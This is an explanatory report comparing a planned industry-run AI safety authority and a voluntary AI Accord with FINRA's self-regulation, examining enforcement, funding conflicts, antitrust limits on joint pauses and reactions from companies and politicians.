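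With narrow exceptions, a firm must belong to FINRA to buy and sell securities for the public. Brokers could once stay out, but most joined because Congress had allowed members to deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. FINRA now oversees more than 3,000 firms.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million more. A federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that FINRA can't sue to collect its fines, so it depends on the threat of exclusion to get paid. The threat works because an expelled firm can no longer legally do the same business.

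FINRA gets most of its money from member fees, which depend partly on members' income and trading volume. It therefore has the same basic conflict of interest as INPO, the nuclear utilities' safety institute. FINRA's rules offer some protection by requiring its board to have more governors from outside the industry than from within it.

Finally, the SEC can overrule FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which seeks public comment on most of them before approving them. The SEC can also change a rule, hear appeals against FINRA's punishments and remove its officers for serious failures. In a 2024 preliminary ruling involving the firm Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court worried that a private company would otherwise be exercising government power with no official in control.

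FINRA has had serious failures. It and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm, but neither they nor the SEC discovered his enormous fraud before he confessed in 2008. Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and held senior posts in the industry's own regulatory association. His case is a warning about bodies that oversee people they know well, and about relying on the government to catch what an industry body misses.

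### What the AI plan lacks

| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary, with three companies involved so far |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's proposal |
| Board | Majority from outside the industry | Not announced |
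| Government supervision | SEC | None, as reported |

Funding is the only feature the companies seem ready to copy, and by itself it is the feature most likely to cause a conflict of interest.

Voluntary membership limits what the authority can demand. If outside testing delayed a new model by four weeks, and the model would have earned $50 million a week, the company would lose $200 million. A fine as large as Robinhood's wouldn't deter a company from skipping the test, even if the authority were certain to catch it. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million, and a company facing one that large could resign. A broker that resigned from FINRA would have to close, but an AI company that left the authority could keep selling its models.

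Resigning might still be embarrassing, particularly for a company that had helped found the authority, and expensive if customers or insurers insisted on membership. Trade discounts gave FINRA's predecessor a similar advantage, but Congress had specifically permitted them. AI companies that pressured outsiders without such permission might break competition law.

The authority would also cover only its members, so attackers could still turn to other developers, as they can with the Frontier Model Forum. FINRA has much less of this problem because unlicensed brokers are breaking the law and the government can shut them down.

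### What competition law allows

American competition law, or antitrust law, starts with the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, regardless of the reasons for them. They usually judge agreements on common technical standards more leniently, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

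If every company agrees to test before release whether its models can help with biological weapons, the agreement has a good chance of being legal. It may slow some releases, but each company can still move as fast as its safeguards allow. An agreement that nobody will release a model for six months carries much more legal risk, because competitors would be agreeing directly to limit what they sell. This difference matters because Amodei has called for a slower pace of development, and a standards body would be an obvious place to arrange a slowdown.

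Good intentions would probably not make such a pause legal. In 1978, a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. The AI companies could argue that a short pause for a specific danger, such as a flaw shared by several models, is different from a permanent ban on price competition. No court has decided that question for AI.

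Companies have two safer ways to slow down. Each can pause alone, as long as it doesn't first agree with the others to do so. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law that makes everyone pause, because American courts protect lobbying even when the law requested would reduce competition. The White House's presence on 3 December offers little protection by itself, because a private agreement doesn't become legal when officials at the meeting support it.

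Standards can also break the law by excluding rivals. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and paid for them to attend its annual meeting. A proposal to allow plastic pipe lost 394 to 390. The steel makers had real arguments about fire, but in 1988 the Supreme Court held that they weren't immune from an antitrust claim just because many governments adopted the association's code as law. An AI authority would run a similar risk if its founders wrote a standard that their rivals couldn't meet and then persuaded cloud companies to refuse those rivals' models.

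A fair procedure reduces the antitrust risk. Under a 2004 US law, a standards organisation that is open, balances interests, allows appeals and notifies the government faces ordinary rather than triple damages if it loses certain antitrust cases. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. A working group of three competitors meeting in private doesn't much resemble the open process the law describes, though the authority could adopt such a process when it launches.

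FINRA has stronger protection from antitrust suits. The Supreme Court has held that some arrangements that would normally break antitrust law are legal in the securities industry because the SEC supervises them. When the AI companies lost federal oversight, they therefore lost both a regulator to back up their rules and their best legal argument for cooperating closely.

European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. A joint pause in training larger models could do both. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits which consumers share, that they couldn't achieve those benefits with fewer restrictions, and that enough competition remains. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines favour standards that are voluntary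 and that anyone can help write through an open procedure. A body that wants to enforce its rules may have trouble meeting the requirement that standards be voluntary.

The Commission also has a precedent for safety standards that are too low. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. The carmakers were allowed to cooperate on technical problems, but not to agree that none would exceed the legal minimum. AI companies should be able to agree on a minimum set of tests as long as each remains free to do more.

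The FTC and the Justice Department share responsibility for antitrust law, so Ferguson could be helping to oversee the Accord as a vice-chair of the Force while his agency decides whether the planned authority is an illegal attempt to exclude competitors. His suspicion of the companies might be useful in the antitrust decision, but it may also make them reluctant to tell the Force about problems that the FTC could use against them.

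### Who supports the two schemes

Supporters argue that voluntary rules can keep up with the technology. The Cato Institute, which generally favours free markets, likes that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for a government licence. It thinks audits could reveal a faulty process before anyone is harmed, and could later help a court decide whether a company had been reckless or had faced a danger nobody foresaw. But it complains that the Accord leaves companies unsure when the government may intervene and with what tools.

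Meta accepted the Accord after refusing to sign the EU's code of practice. At the White House, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Meta gave up little by signing, since it can choose its own auditor and no regulator will enforce the text. Its signature doesn't commit it to joining the authority.

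Nvidia signed too, although Huang had said two weeks earlier that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science" and that such predictions were irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to most large AI developers, so a slowdown would reduce its sales, while audits of its customers' models would cost it very little. Huang could therefore consistently support audits and oppose a slowdown.

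Smaller developers have more to fear. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that publishes the weights of some of its models. He accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. The signatories expect that "it may make sense to codify" their four layers in law. AI Central argues that if Congress does so, the six companies will already comply, while open-weight developers and independent researchers will have to pay for new teams and auditors.

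That criticism of the process is fair, and the cost to small developers would be real. But misuse raises a more fundamental problem than cost, because the first layer includes monitoring a model after release, and a developer can't monitor a model that strangers run on their own computers. A law that copied the Accord would have to exempt open models from monitoring, require stricter tests before their release, or effectively ban the most capable ones. Developers of open models should have a say in that choice, and a standard written by three companies that mostly sell access to closed models is likely to give too little weight to the benefits of open ones.

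Others want the government to write the rules. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster", and Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Super Intelligence Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. The companies had asked for binding federal oversight in September. They may have settled for what Trump would sign, since, according to AI Central, the Accord requires less than any of them had publicly demanded.

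In Britain, companies have backed another voluntary text. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a reception at Buckingham Palace, where King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI. One principle, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, does want regulation and plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to gather countries willing to work on it.
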